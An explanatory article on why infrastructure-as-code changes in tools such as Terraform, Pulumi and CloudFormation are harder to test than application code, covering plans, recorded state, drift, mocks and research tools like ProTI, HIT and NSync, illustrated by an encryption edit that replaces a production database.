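# Why infrastructure changes are harder to test before deployment than application code

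## What a test before deployment shows, and what an infrastructure change is

An online service is a program that runs on infrastructure: servers, networks, databases and the permissions that control who can access them. Engineers edit the program's code, called application code, to add features or fix faults. They change the infrastructure to add capacity, tighten security or move to a newer database. Most organisations rent at least some infrastructure from a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. *Simplifying Cloud Management with Cloudless Computing* (Qiu, Kon and colleagues, 2023) reports that 94% of enterprises use cloud services in some form. A cloud provider runs the machines and offers programming interfaces (APIs) that customers use to create, change and delete resources. A resource is one thing the provider manages for a customer, such as a virtual machine, a database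 or an access policy.

An engineer can make these changes by hand in the provider's web console. Many teams instead write infrastructure code, which consists of files describing the resources they want, and use a tool to create them. Terraform, from HashiCorp, and Pulumi work with several providers, while CloudFormation is Amazon's own tool. Teams keep infrastructure code in version control and review each other's edits, much as they do with software. Testing has served application code well, and O'Reilly's *Core Practice*, a chapter of the handbook *Infrastructure as Code*, starts from the expectation that it should help infrastructure code too. Testing does help, but less than it helps application code, because the effect of an infrastructure file depends on a good deal that is not in the file.

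### Tests, staging and production

A test consists of inputs that the tester controls, an execution, and a rule for judging the result, which computer scientists call the oracle. Suppose a shop's program has a function that computes postage. The tester supplies a weight of two kilograms and an address in Norway, runs the function, and applies the oracle by comparing the answer with the correct price. Programmers call this a unit test because it tests one small piece of the program alone. If the function also looks up an exchange rate over the network, the tester replaces the lookup with a mock, which returns a prepared answer, so that the tester controls this input too.

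A unit test of this kind takes milliseconds, gives the same result on a laptop today as on a server next month, and harms nobody when it fails. A pass shows only that the code behaves correctly for the tested inputs, as far as this oracle can detect. Confidence about the live system also requires assuming that it will run the same code on similar inputs, which is usually reasonable for a postage function.

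Some faults appear only when all the parts run together, so many teams also keep a staging environment, which is a copy of the system used for testing. The copy is normally smaller than the original and has no real users. The original system, which users depend on, is called production, and deployment means putting a change into production.

### From code to a changed system

The Terraform code below describes a production database on Amazon RDS, a managed database service from Amazon Web Services (AWS). An engineer has just added the `storage_encrypted` line to encrypt the data on disk. The other lines have not changed since the team created the database.

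```
resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
  identifier          = "orders-production"
  engine              = "postgres"
  instance_class      = "db.m7i.large"
  allocated_storage   = 200
  username            = "shop"
  password            = var.db_password
  skip_final_snapshot = true
  storage_encrypted   = true    # the added line
}
```

The file describes the infrastructure that should exist, and Terraform works out the steps to create, alter or delete resources. To do this, it needs a record of what it has already built. According to HashiCorp's *State*, the main purpose of this record is to link each resource in the code to a real object at the provider. In the example from HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, the name "foo" in the code corresponds to the virtual machine `i-abcd1234` at AWS. Early prototypes of Terraform had no such record and relied on labels attached to the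 resources, which failed because some resources and providers do not support labels. The record also holds the dependencies between resources. Terraform needs these when an engineer removes a resource from the code, because the remaining code no longer shows what must be deleted first.

Terraform uses the code and the record to produce a plan. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform reads the current settings of the objects it already manages, updates the record, compares the code with the record, and proposes actions that would make the objects match the code. Planning changes nothing at the provider, so engineers also call it a dry run.

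The apply step then carries out the list through the provider's APIs. According to HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure*, the apply command by default makes a fresh plan and asks a person to approve it before carrying it out. A team can also save a plan and run it later. Terraform then performs the approved actions even if the code or the real infrastructure has changed since the plan was made.

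Most actions in a plan are creations, deletions or updates in place. Some settings cannot be updated in place because the provider's API does not support it. If one of these settings changes, the plan contains a replacement. By default, Terraform destroys the existing object and then creates a new one with the new settings, according to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*.

### What determines the result

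Two lines of notation summarise the cycle. Let *c* be the code and *r* the recorded state. The plan *d* is the difference between them:

*d* = diff(*c*, *r*)

Let *s* be the actual state, that is, what exists at the provider when the apply begins. Let *e* be whatever other people and programs do to the system in the meantime, and let *P* be the provider's behaviour, which depends on the time *t*. The state after the change is then

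*s′* = *P*(*d*, *s*, *e*, *t*)

The second line does not include the code, which reaches the provider only through the plan. The plan depends on the record as much as on the code. If an engineer runs the ten lines above in an empty test account, *r* is empty, *d* is a single creation, and the result is an encrypted database. When the same code runs in production, *r* contains an unencrypted database, so *d* becomes a deletion followed by a creation.

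A unit test of the postage function controls everything that affects the result, while a test of infrastructure code controls only *c* and can at best copy some of the other factors.

Terraform normally refreshes the record *r* before each plan, but querying each resource takes hundreds of milliseconds, and providers limit how many queries a customer may send. HashiCorp reports that larger users often turn the refresh off and treat the stored values as correct. If someone has changed a resource by hand since the last refresh, the record no longer matches the resource, which engineers call drift, and Terraform bases its plan on incorrect values.

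As for *e*, HashiCorp warns that other changes to the system may give an edit a different effect from the one an earlier plan showed, and advises checking the final plan again before applying it. There can be a long time in which other changes may interfere. OpenFabr's *Resource*, an older copy of the documentation for Terraform's AWS plug-in, gives default time limits of 40 minutes for creating an RDS database and 60 minutes for deleting one. Qiu and colleagues note that whole deployments sometimes take hours or even days.

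The customer has no control over *P*. Qiu and colleagues observe that the provider, not the tool, ultimately decides whether a configuration is correct, that providers differ in what they accept, and that their behaviour changes as they add features. Blue/green deployment, an RDS feature, is one example. AWS makes a synchronised copy of a production database, engineers change the copy, and AWS then switches users over to it, making it the production database. AWS's *Using Amazon RDS Blue/Green Deployments for database updates* gives the interruption as typically under one minute. In January 2026, AWS's *Amazon RDS Blue/Green Deployments reduces downtime to under five seconds* (2026) announced a faster switchover, typically five seconds or less for databases in a single region. A team that had timed a switchover the month before could no longer rely on its measurement.

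Even the diff function can change. Google Cloud's *Types of breaking changes*, written for developers of Terraform's Google Cloud plug-in, describes what happens when they change a default value. Terraform will propose changing that setting for every user who left it blank, even though they have edited nothing. If the setting can't be updated in place, Terraform will propose destroying and recreating the resource. A team can at least keep the plug-in at a fixed version and upgrade when it chooses, but it can't do the same with the cloud provider.

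A passed infrastructure test therefore shows that the change worked with this code, stand-ins for the record and the actual state, few or no other people working at the same time, and the provider as it was during the test. The change will also work in production if none of the differences between the test and production affects the outcome, but the test provides little evidence about whether any of them will.

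### One added line, one replaced database

Adding the line in the example is the obvious response to two AWS checks. The automatic compliance rule *rds-storage-encrypted* marks a database without storage encryption as non-compliant, and AWS's code scanner reports the missing encryption as a high-severity finding.

According to AWS's *Encrypting Amazon RDS resources*, RDS can encrypt a database only when creating it. Turning on encryption in the code for an existing database is therefore dangerous, since Terraform has to replace the database to apply the change. An engineer could easily miss this in the documentation. OpenFabr's copy of the Terraform documentation marks several settings, including the database's identifier, with "Forces new resource", but it doesn't mark the encryption setting.

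Users have learned of this from their plans. In the forum thread *Terraform attempts to destroy existing `aws_db_instance`*, an engineer added the same line to similar code and found that the plan would destroy the database. Another participant traced the behaviour to a flag named `ForceNew` in the plug-in's source code. In a second thread, *RDS PostGres instance being destroyed and Created*, a user reported a replacement after a minor edit elsewhere in the code. The only cause they could find was the encryption setting changing from false to true.

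AWS's reference page states explicitly that CloudFormation also has to replace the database, and that the data is lost unless someone takes a snapshot (a saved copy of the database at one moment) beforehand. CloudFormation creates the new database before it deletes the old one, while Terraform by default deletes the old one first. With code like that above, neither tool copies the data across, so the new database starts empty.

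The engineer can still get an encrypted database another way. AWS describes taking a snapshot, making an encrypted copy of it and restoring a new database from that copy. The new database lacks anything users write after the snapshot, so someone has to stop the applications first and point them at the new database afterwards. A blue/green deployment can also do the job, but whether it is available depends on *t*. OpenFabr's older copy lists MySQL and MariaDB as the only engines RDS supports for it, whereas AWS now includes PostgreSQL, the engine in the example. Either way, making the change safely takes several steps on live data, none of which the added line describes.

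Most checks before deployment would let the line through. Its grammar is correct. The code scanner would pass it, and the compliance rule would pass even after the apply, when an encrypted, empty database had replaced the old one, because both check only encryption. A trial in an empty account would succeed. The plan against production does show the replacement, and in the first forum case Terraform stopped because the engineer had set `prevent_destroy`, an option that forbids plans from destroying the database. For an infrastructure fault, this one is easy to catch. But the entry in the plan looks the same whether the database holds ten years of orders or a few rows of test data, and it does not show whether a usable snapshot exists, so the person who approves the plan has to know both already.

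### Hard to test, likely to be wrong, harmful when wrong

People often run these three properties together, and a small formula keeps them apart. Let *p* be the probability that a change contains a fault, *q* the probability that tests catch the fault before deployment, and *h* the average harm done by a fault that gets through. The expected damage per change is

*p* × (1 − *q*) × *h*

A change that is hard to test has a low *q*, but its *p* and *h* can be high or low. An engineer may get such a change right nearly every time. In an invented example, engineers make a fault in 2% of changes of either sort, and tests catch 90% of the faults in application code but only 50% of those in infrastructure code. Then 0.2% of application changes and 1% of infrastructure changes reach production with a fault. The infrastructure rate is five times the application rate, although engineers make faults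 equally often in both. The example doesn't show which faults do more harm.

All the combinations occur. A request for more servers than the provider allows the account may pass every earlier check, but it often does little harm because the provider refuses it. A rounding error in the postage function is easy to test for, but it can overcharge customers for a year if nobody writes the test. In the encryption example, the three quantities depend on different things even though the edit is the same. *p* is high for anyone who does not know the restriction, *q* is high if someone reads the plan carefully, and *h* is close to zero for a scratch database but may be ruinous for the shop's orders.

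Infrastructure changes are typically harder to test than application code, but there are exceptions. Application code also writes to databases and calls outside services, and a release that restructures a large production table can be as hard to rehearse as any change to a network. Some infrastructure code is almost as easy to test as the postage function. Qiu and colleagues point out that engineers write Pulumi programs in ordinary programming languages, so a routine that computes network addresses can have unit tests like any other. A team can also build a network with no data in it, inspect it and delete it.

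Still, when an ordinary application release goes wrong, the team can usually restore the old behaviour by putting the previous version back. Restoring the previous version of the database file means removing the line about encryption. Because RDS cannot switch encryption off on an existing database either, Terraform would plan another replacement, which would create a second empty database, this time unencrypted.

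## The tests available for infrastructure code and what each leaves out

Before an infrastructure change reaches production, engineers can scan the code, do a dry run, run the code against mocks, or deploy a temporary copy of the infrastructure. None of these methods covers all the factors that determine the result in the formula above: the code (*c*), the recorded state (*r*), the actual state (*s*), other people's changes (*e*) and the provider's behaviour at the time (*P* and *t*).

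Wrong settings are the most common faults for these tests to catch. For *A Defect Taxonomy for Infrastructure as Code*, Oliveira, Paiva and colleagues (2025) read 3,364 commits (saved edits) that dealt with faults in 285 open-source projects and sorted them into eight categories. They then ran an automatic classifier over 541 repositories, including 94 private projects at the e-commerce company VTEX and the bank Nubank. Wrong settings and values were the most frequent category throughout.

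Some wrong settings are much easier to detect than others. *Automated Infrastructure as Code Program Testing*, by Sokolowski, Spielmann and Salvaneschi, gives the example of a server with the address 400.0.0.1, which is impossible because no part of such an address can exceed 255. The address 192.168.1.2 is possible, but not for a server in a subnet (a section of a network) whose addresses all begin with 192.168.0, so a test has to compare the server with its subnet to find the fault. Other settings are wrong only because they don't meet the team's needs. A 20-gigabyte database is valid, and no general rule would flag it for a shop that needs 200 gigabytes.

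### Static checks

A static check reads the code without running it. The simplest ones check syntax and the names and types of settings. Others check the content against rules. The scanner Checkov, for example, compares Terraform code with a list of security policies. Static checks typically take seconds and need no cloud account.

They control and use only *c*, so they return the same result for an empty test account as for production. This is why AWS's code scanner would pass the encryption change.

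### Dry runs

A dry run adds the recorded state *r*, which is why Terraform's plan could show that replacement. It takes a few seconds for a small system. Its main gap is values that do not exist until the provider creates something, such as the address of a new server.

Sokolowski and colleagues demonstrate the gap with a small website written for Pulumi. The site shows one word, which Pulumi picks at random during deployment. In simplified form, the program is:

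```
words  = ["software", "is", "great"]     # indices 0, 1, 2
number = RandomInteger(from 0 to 3)      # can be 3

once number is known:
    create a page showing uppercase(words[number])
```

Programmers count list positions from zero, so the three words have the indices 0, 1 and 2. The author used the length of the list as the upper limit for the random number and forgot to subtract one, so the number can also be 3. When it is, there is no word to capitalise and the program crashes, which should happen in about one fresh deployment in four.

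A dry run misses the fault. Pulumi draws the number only when it deploys, so a dry run skips the code that depends on it. A successful deployment doesn't rule out the fault either. Pulumi saves the number, so a site that got 1 will keep working until someone deploys a new copy or changes the range, for example by adding a word.

Infrastructure code has many values that aren't known until deployment, because one resource often needs the address or identifier of another. Terraform's plans mark these values as "known after apply".

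### Unit tests with mocks

To unit-test the website, an engineer has to replace the storage bucket that holds the site, the random number and the page with mocks. Pulumi makes this easy, and a mock that returns nothing takes only a few lines, but it tests very little. A useful mock must reject settings that the provider would reject and return realistic values for the rest of the program to use. To expose the website's fault, the mocked random number must sometimes be 3, and an engineer who thought of that would probably have noticed the fault already.

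Sokolowski and colleagues expect good mocks to need several times as much code as the program they test. Engineers may also have to revise the mocks whenever the program changes.

In principle, a unit test controls every term in the formula, since the engineer supplies stand-ins for *r*, *s* and *P* and nobody else is making changes. But the stand-in for *P* contains only what the engineer believes about the provider. An engineer who thinks RDS can encrypt an existing database will write a stand-in that allows it, and the test will pass. Emulators, which are ready-made local imitations of cloud services, save the engineer from writing stand-ins but can also misrepresent the provider.

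Terraform has had its own test command since version 1.6, which HashiCorp released in 2023. Each test runs a plan or an apply, then checks conditions that the engineer has written. Version 1.7 added mocks, in which Terraform fills in the values the provider would have returned, using random text for strings and zero for numbers unless the engineer specifies others. In a Terraform version of the random-word website, the mocked number would therefore always be 0, which selects the first word, and the test would pass.

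### Trial deployments

Instead of imitating the provider, engineers can deploy the code in a separate account. Pulumi offers property tests, which check each resource's settings against a set of rules just before Pulumi creates it and can also check the settings that the provider reports afterwards. An end-to-end test uses the deployed infrastructure, for instance by opening the website and checking that a word appears. For CloudFormation, AWS's *CloudFormation best practices* suggests TaskCat, which creates the infrastructure in each region the engineer chooses and reports a pass or fail for each.

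These tests use the real provider, so the engineer doesn't have to guess at *P*. But they usually start from an empty account that nobody else is working in, so *r* and *s* are unlike production and *e* is missing. To test the encryption change properly, a team would have to deploy the old version, put data in the database, apply the new version and check whether the data was still there.

A team at the software company Atlassian manages more than 22 clusters (groups of servers) with Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, and runs end-to-end tests on the infrastructure after every change to the main version of the code. When the team created and destroyed clusters in quick succession, new permissions could take up to two minutes to start working, and Terraform failed if it used them sooner, so the team added a two-minute pause. Attaching a gateway to the network took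 around ten minutes more, so the team kept the gateway and the network from one test to the next. This made the tests faster, but they no longer covered the creation of those parts.

Removing the temporary infrastructure was difficult too. The team had protected some important database servers with `prevent_destroy`, the option that saved the database in the forum thread, so Terraform would not delete them. Interrupted tests could also leave Terraform's record needing manual repair. The team switched to aws-nuke, a program that repeatedly tries to delete everything in an account until nothing is left, and more than 300 test builds then cleaned up without a failure. This is a sensible solution for an account with nothing valuable in it, but the tests do not check how Terraform would delete the infrastructure in production.

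*AWS launches Express mode for faster CloudFormation* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a new mode that ends a deployment once CloudFormation has applied the settings, without waiting for the longer checks that resources have stabilised. AWS says this can make some deployments up to four times faster. A test that stops at this point finishes sooner, but it does not show that the resources work. The mode also turns off automatic rollback by default. InfoQ (2026) quotes Michał Piszczek, chief technology officer at Archdesk, who considers this fine for throwaway infrastructure but risky for anything someone has to debug in the middle of the night.

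### The testing dilemma and ProTI

Sokolowski and colleagues describe a dilemma in which engineers must either put a great deal of effort into mocks or accept slow and sometimes expensive tests. The slowness matters because a trial deployment tests only one set of values at a time, as Sokolowski and Salvaneschi point out in *Towards Reliable Infrastructure as Code*, and a single run can take from tens of seconds to several hours.

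The random-word website shows how quickly the time adds up. If each fresh deployment has a one-in-four chance of failing, the probability that *n* deployments all succeed is

(3/4)<sup>*n*</sup>

It takes 11 deployments to bring this below 5%. An end-to-end test of the faulty website took 58 seconds on average, so it would take almost 11 minutes to run 11 tests to find one mistake in a program of about twenty lines. Adding a database to the website raised the average to more than four minutes, and 11 tests would take about 49 minutes.

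ProTI tests Pulumi programs without deploying anything and generates the mocks automatically. Pulumi's plug-ins include a machine-readable description of every resource type, which lists the settings it accepts, the values it returns and the type of each. When the program tries to create a resource, ProTI intercepts the attempt and checks the settings against this description. It then returns random values of the right types, favouring very large and very small ones, and the program continues as if the resource existed. ProTI repeats the whole program with new values, up to 100 times in the experiments. In public programs that passed, each repetition took about a quarter of a second on average.

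The researchers tried ProTI and the existing methods on several versions of the website, ten times each. The table gives average times, and its last column shows how often each method found the out-of-range number.

| Method | Terms it uses | Faulty website | Correct website with a database | Found the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test with empty mocks | *c* | 2.7 s | 3.1 s | never |
| Dry run | *c*, *r* | 3.4 s | 8.4 s | never |
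| Property test with deployment | *c*, real *P* | 9.6 s | 189.9 s | sometimes |
| End-to-end test | *c*, real *P* | 58.4 s | 265.7 s | sometimes |
| ProTI | *c*, generated values for *P* | 7.6 s | 39.6 s | always |

The dry run did better on another version, in which a bucket setting had the wrong type. It found that fault every time, while the unit test with empty mocks missed it.

ProTI also reported a fault in the corrected website. Pulumi defines the random value only as a number, so ProTI can supply fractions or values far outside the range, which the real service would never return. An engineer can prevent this by adding a short specification to the program that limits the value to integers within the range. With that specification, ProTI passed the corrected website and still found the fault in the faulty one after two to six repetitions.

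Sokolowski and colleagues then ran ProTI on 6,081 public Pulumi programs. It could test about 40% of them with no extra work from the engineer. Most of the others failed before testing began, often because a software library was missing or incompatible. ProTI reported problems in 68% of the programs it could test, but this is not a fault rate, because the most frequent causes were an incomplete setup (659 programs), mocks that failed (468) and missing type descriptions (416). It flagged the resource settings themselves as invalid in only 58 programs. Since nobody knew beforehand which programs had faults, the experiment cannot show how many faults ProTI missed or how many of its reports were wrong.

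Better descriptions would make ProTI more accurate, but it would still leave out *r*, *s* and *e*. ProTI checks the infrastructure a program defines without comparing it to the infrastructure that exists, so this kind of check would also pass the encryption change.

### CloudFormation's pre-deployment validation

CloudFormation now checks some changes against the account where they will run. AWS (2025) introduced this pre-deployment validation in November 2025 with three checks, and AWS's *Validate stack deployments* now lists six. Two run whenever CloudFormation creates or updates a stack, a group of resources it manages together. One compares the settings with AWS's description of each resource type, and the other looks for existing resources with the same name. If either finds an error, CloudFormation stops before it creates anything.

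The other four checks run only when an engineer asks for a change set, which is CloudFormation's term for a plan, and they only produce warnings. They look for:

- storage buckets that the change would delete although they still contain files
- repositories of program images that are not ready for deletion
- requests that would exceed a quota
- a conflict between two recorders for AWS Config, a service that tracks changes to resources

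AWS's *Accelerate infrastructure development with CloudFormation pre-deployment validation and simplified troubleshooting* gives an example of a problem that this validation catches and a static check misses. An engineer corrects a typo in a bucket's name, so CloudFormation has to create a new bucket and delete the old one. The old bucket still holds image files from testing, and AWS's storage service only deletes empty buckets. The validation takes about five seconds and warns the engineer before the deployment starts. The code doesn't show whether the bucket is empty, so CloudFormation has to check the actual state *s*.

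AWS states that validation "doesn't guarantee that your deployment will succeed". The bucket check detects only files, not access policies that might also prevent deletion. Validation does not support many resource types, including one common type of access policy and DNS records, which connect web addresses to servers. It can also raise false alarms, which AWS gives as one reason to switch it off. According to the AWS launch notice, a validated change can still fail because of resource limits or service-specific rules. Validation results, like plans, can go out of date.

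All six checks test for conditions that could make a deployment fail, but a successful deployment can also do damage. A non-empty bucket triggers a warning because the storage service would block its deletion. RDS does not block the deletion of a database just because it contains data, and none of the six checks covers the database in the encryption example.

### Difficulty or habit

Few public projects contain tests of infrastructure code. In August 2022, Sokolowski and colleagues searched 12,945 Pulumi projects on GitHub and found unit tests in 118, property tests in 33 and end-to-end tests in 22. Earlier studies had found tests in more than half of public software projects. The comparison is a little unfair to Pulumi users, because the collection includes an unknown number of examples and toy projects. The search also relied on keywords and file types, so it would have missed an engineer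 who deploys to a test account and looks at the result. Such informal trials may explain Sokolowski and Salvaneschi's impression that developers rely mainly on integration tests, which deploy real resources.

*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) examined 349,156 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from January 2025 to May 2026, most of them for Terraform. Of the pull requests by humans, 14% changed at least one test or example file. For AI coding agents the share was 9% to 11%, even though their pull requests were typically about four times as long. These figures suggest that most infrastructure changes still arrive without a new or revised test. They cannot be used to tell whether testing has become more common since 2022, because they cover changes rather than projects and count examples along with tests.

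Developers say infrastructure code is hard to test. Guerriero and colleagues interviewed 44 senior developers about it, and Sokolowski and colleagues report that "impossible testing" was one of the two differences from ordinary software that the developers mentioned most. These are developers' beliefs, and some may have called testing impossible without having tried it.

Tests are much more common in projects that use AWS's Cloud Development Kit (CDK) than in Pulumi projects. Sokolowski and colleagues believe this is because CDK programs are simpler to unit test. A CDK program runs to the end and produces a file, which CloudFormation then deploys. Unlike the random-word program, it cannot use values from deployed resources, so its unit tests need no mocks. But new CDK projects also come with a sample test, which new Pulumi projects lack, so some of the gap may come from habit, or even from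 sample files that nobody has touched.

Teams also neglect checks that are easy to run. *Exploring Security Practices in Infrastructure as Code* (2023) describes a Checkov scan of 812 public Terraform projects, in which code for AWS passed 76.5% of the checks and code for Google Cloud passed 64%. A team may have good reasons to ignore some rules, but the scan needs neither mocks nor a deployment, so the difficulty of testing does not explain why so many checks failed.

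Habit probably explains part of the shortage, but the contrast between CDK and Pulumi suggests that the effort of writing mocks also matters. That effort is easier to justify for shared code, because a test in a shared module can protect everyone who uses it, while a test that a team writes for its own production system protects only that system. *Evaluating Infrastructure as Code Testing Practices in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Hamzabegovic, 2026) examines 25 projects that test their infrastructure code, and most of them are modules, plug-ins and tools for other teams to reuse.

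## Shared state and drift

Even a well-tested module runs in production against infrastructure that other people and programs have changed and may still be changing. Computer scientists call this mutable shared state, meaning that several parties can read and change it, so one party's actions can alter the effect of another's. The shop's orders database is mutable shared state, as are its network and the policies that control who can connect to it. The postage function has none, because its result depends only on its inputs.

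### Three mismatches

Shared state causes problems when the code differs from the recorded state, when the recorded state differs from the actual state, or when the state changes between the plan and the apply.

A difference between the code and the record is usually intended, since Terraform uses it to work out what to change. The difference causes harm when someone plans from an old copy of the code. Suppose Ana adds a cache server to the shop's infrastructure and applies the change before sharing her code. Ben, whose copy lacks the cache server, edits a label on another server and runs a plan. Because the record lists the cache server and Ben's code does not, Terraform proposes deleting it. Ben's edit is correct and would have worked in an empty test account, where there is no cache server to delete.

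The record can also be wrong about what exists. IBM, which now owns HashiCorp, describes a run that recreated a resource but failed before uploading the final version of the record. The resource existed, but the record no longer listed it, so someone had to link the two again. Terraform itself has caused worse mismatches. HashiCorp says that in versions 1.1.0 and 1.1.1, some applies reported success but saved an empty record, so Terraform no longer tracked anything it had built.

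Drift is a difference between the actual state and the record or the code, and it can make correct code produce a harmful plan. Suppose the orders database is overloaded on the busiest day of the year, and the engineer on call uses the web console to move it from a `large` machine to a `2xlarge`, four times the size. A week later, a colleague adds a harmless label to the database's code and deploys it. The table tracks the machine's size, a setting the colleague did not edit.

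| Moment | Code | Recorded state | Actual state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the busy day | large | large | large |
| After the change in the console | large | large | 2xlarge |
| After Terraform refreshes the record | large | 2xlarge | 2xlarge |
| After the apply | large | large | large |

The plan adds the new label and shrinks the database. If the team had turned off the refresh to save time, the record would still have listed the database as `large`, and the plan would have added only the label. The database would have stayed on the larger machine until someone ran a plan with the refresh on.

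A correct Terraform plan can become wrong before Terraform applies it. Suppose a plan saved at 10 a.m. calls for deleting an unused server. At noon, another team starts sending its reports to that server. When a manager approves the plan at 3 p.m., Terraform deletes the server.

Terraform checks for stale plans, but the check covers only the record. The forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains that the record has a serial number that goes up with every new version. A saved plan includes the serial number of the record it came from, and Terraform rejects the plan if the record has changed since. The noon change did not pass through this record, so the serial number stayed the same.

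### How drift arises

Engineers often have good reasons to change infrastructure directly instead of through code. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes three from interviews at a major cloud provider. During an incident, engineers need a fix to work immediately. When tuning performance, they may try many settings, and each attempt takes one click in a dashboard but an edit and a deployment in Terraform. While debugging, they turn on extra logging they expect to need only briefly. The drift remains if nobody copies the final settings into the code.

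Programs cause drift too. Autoscaling adds servers when traffic rises and removes them when it falls, so the number of servers regularly differs from the number in the code. Faults at the provider can have a similar effect. In an example from *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026), an unreliable API creates a server without its firewall rules while Terraform reports success. Drift also comes from the changed plug-in defaults that Google Cloud warns its developers about.

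Drift seems to be common, but the evidence is thin. *Demo: tfdrift* (Bhagvanthakur, 2026) cites a report that two-thirds of organisations see measurable drift every week. The report comes from Firefly, which sells software for managing drift.

Much drift is harmless, which makes the harmful kind easier to overlook. Bhagvanthakur introduced 62 changes into a test environment on AWS, of which 34 came from autoscaling and only eight affected security. Terraform's plan reported all 62 without ranking them. The tool tfdrift, which ranks changes by fixed rules, cut the list to 17 and kept seven of the eight security changes. Bhagvanthakur chose the mix of changes, so the experiment does not measure how much drift in a real account is harmless.

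A plan can also miss drift. According to IBM's *New Feature*, Terraform versions since 0.15.4 report changes made outside Terraform, where earlier versions silently updated the record. But Terraform only looks up resources it already manages. Yang and colleagues note that it will not find a subnet that an engineer created in the console. Some commercial tools scan the whole account instead, which requires constant API calls and can exceed the provider's API limits.

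### Why a fresh environment hides drift

When a team deploys its code *c* in an empty account, the code, the record and the actual state all agree afterwards, because nobody else has worked there. If the team then tries out an edited version, *c′*, the plan contains only the edit:

*d*<sub>test</sub> = diff(*c′*, *c*)

Production has a history. Let *δ* stand for the drift that has built up in the resources Terraform manages. After a refresh, the record describes the old code plus the drift, so the plan is

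*d*<sub>production</sub> = diff(*c′*, *c* + *δ*)

The production plan includes both the intended edit and steps that undo the drift, such as shrinking a database. Repeating the trial in the test account does not reveal those extra steps, because the drift is absent there. The team could reproduce the drift in the test account, but only if it already knew about it.

Many faults in infrastructure code appear only when the system starts in a particular state. *When Your Infrastructure Is a Buggy Program* (Drosos, Sotiropoulos and colleagues, 2024) examined 360 faults in code for Ansible, Puppet and Chef, three tools that mainly install and configure software on existing machines. Of these, 188 (52%) depended on the starting state. For 119 of the 188, the faulty code cannot produce the necessary state itself, so running it repeatedly in a clean environment would never expose the fault. For example,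 an Ansible component that reads the settings of a PostgreSQL database failed only if the database had a particular extension. The other 69 appear only in a state left by an earlier run of the same code. A Chef component for managing containers (isolated packages of software) worked the first time and then needlessly restarted the container on every later run.

These proportions may not hold for Terraform. In the reusable components that inspect and alter a machine, 65% of the faults depended on the starting state, compared with 33% in the programs that engineers build from those components. Terraform's closest equivalent to these components is its plug-ins, so many state-dependent faults may be in code that Terraform users do not write.

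Drosos and colleagues also took 54 faults from projects with relevant tests and ran those tests on the code as it was just before each repair. The tests passed in all 54 cases. This result makes the tests look worse than they are, because developers usually fix the faults that their tests catch before anyone reports them, and the researchers had left out repairs that came with new tests. On average, the tests ran only half of the code.

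The behavior of an infrastructure program can also depend on the state of the resources it creates. *Hybrid Fuzzing of Infrastructure as Code Programs* (Coppa, Sokolowski and Salvaneschi, 2025) gives the example of a Pulumi program that creates a second server only if the first server's status is "running". ProTI, which generates mocks automatically, uses only the status value's type, which is text. It supplies random text that will almost never be "running", so it is unlikely to test the code that creates the second server.

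The researchers' tool, HIT, uses hybrid fuzzing, which combines random values with a more systematic search. In some runs, HIT tracks every condition the program checks, then uses a constraint solver to find values that would send the program down the other branch. In the example, this produces "running" as early as the second round.

HIT ran more of the code than ProTI in six of ten test programs and the same amount in the other four, but took roughly 6 to 21 times as long. The comparison favours HIT because the researchers had asked GPT-4o to write programs whose behaviour depends on the state of resources. They also measured how much code ran rather than how many faults each tool found. HIT generates the resource states itself, so it can test what a program would do with a stopped server but cannot detect whether production has one.

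The tools that compare the desired state with the existing one can also have faults. *State Reconciliation Defects in Infrastructure as Code* (Hassan, Salvador and colleagues, 2024) identified 5,110 defects in the part of Ansible that makes this comparison and applies the resulting changes. Some faults appear only over several deployments, so *Metamorphic Testing for Infrastructure-as-Code Engines* (Spielmann, Zakhour and colleagues, 2026) tests Terraform and Pulumi with different series of edits that should produce the same infrastructure, such as creating one server, or creating two and removing one. If the results differ, the tool has a fault. These tests reached code that the tools' official tests had never run, and Terraform's developers adopted three of them. The tests use mocks in place of a cloud provider, so they can find mistakes in how Terraform handles a history of edits but can't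 detect drift in a real cloud account.

### Writing drift back into the code

A team that finds drift can undo the manual change or add it to the code. Undoing it is easy because Terraform's plan already lists the changes needed to reverse it. To add it, an engineer has to find out exactly what changed and describe it in a way that fits the existing code. NSync, from Yang and colleagues, automates this second option with an AI agent, which carries out a task in several steps by calling tools.

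NSync starts from CloudTrail, the AWS service that logs API calls. The console, the command line and Terraform all make changes through API calls, so CloudTrail logs a change whichever one an engineer uses. NSync discards calls that failed or only read information. A language model then labels each remaining call as a creation, deletion, update, attachment or detachment. This takes some interpretation because the names of the calls can mislead. For example, `RunInstances` creates servers, while `CreateTags` only updates something that already exists. Finally, fixed rules reduce the calls to their net effect. If someone attached a disk, detached it and attached it again, NSync keeps one attachment.

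The agent then edits the Terraform code to match. It can't test the edit by applying it, since that would change the live system. Terraform's ordinary plan is also a poor guide, because it takes the old code as correct and lists steps to undo the manual change. NSync therefore gives the agent a read-only report listing each resource that still differs from the code and where the code describes it. The agent uses this report to revise its edit, and it can save notes on what worked for later repairs to the same project.

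Yang and colleagues measured NSync's accuracy on cases of drift with known answers. To create them, they used a language model to write altered versions of the code in five public Terraform projects, with 47 to 1,930 resources each. Most of the alterations came from AWS's instructions for routine maintenance. The researchers deployed each altered version from a separate workspace, so that the original project had no record of the change, then used NSync to repair the original code.

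This gave 372 cases. NSync produced a correct repair in at least one of three tries for 97% of them, compared with 71% for a general-purpose agent using the same language model. On a single try, the figures were 80% and 49%. The single-try figure is closer to what a team could expect, because a team wouldn't have a known correct repair to check the three tries against. The general-purpose agent sometimes misread Terraform's plan and concluded that applying the old code would solve the problem. The model was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and newer models might do better with or without NSync's tools.

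NSync assumes the team wants to keep every change. If an engineer opened a network port during an incident and forgot to close it, NSync would add the open port to the code. The code, the record and the actual state would then match, and Terraform would keep the port open.

### Detecting drift with unreliable tools

Terraform and NSync both rely on accurate information about the infrastructure. According to HashiCorp, if a Terraform plug-in lacks permission to read certain resources, the plan may include creating them even though they already exist.

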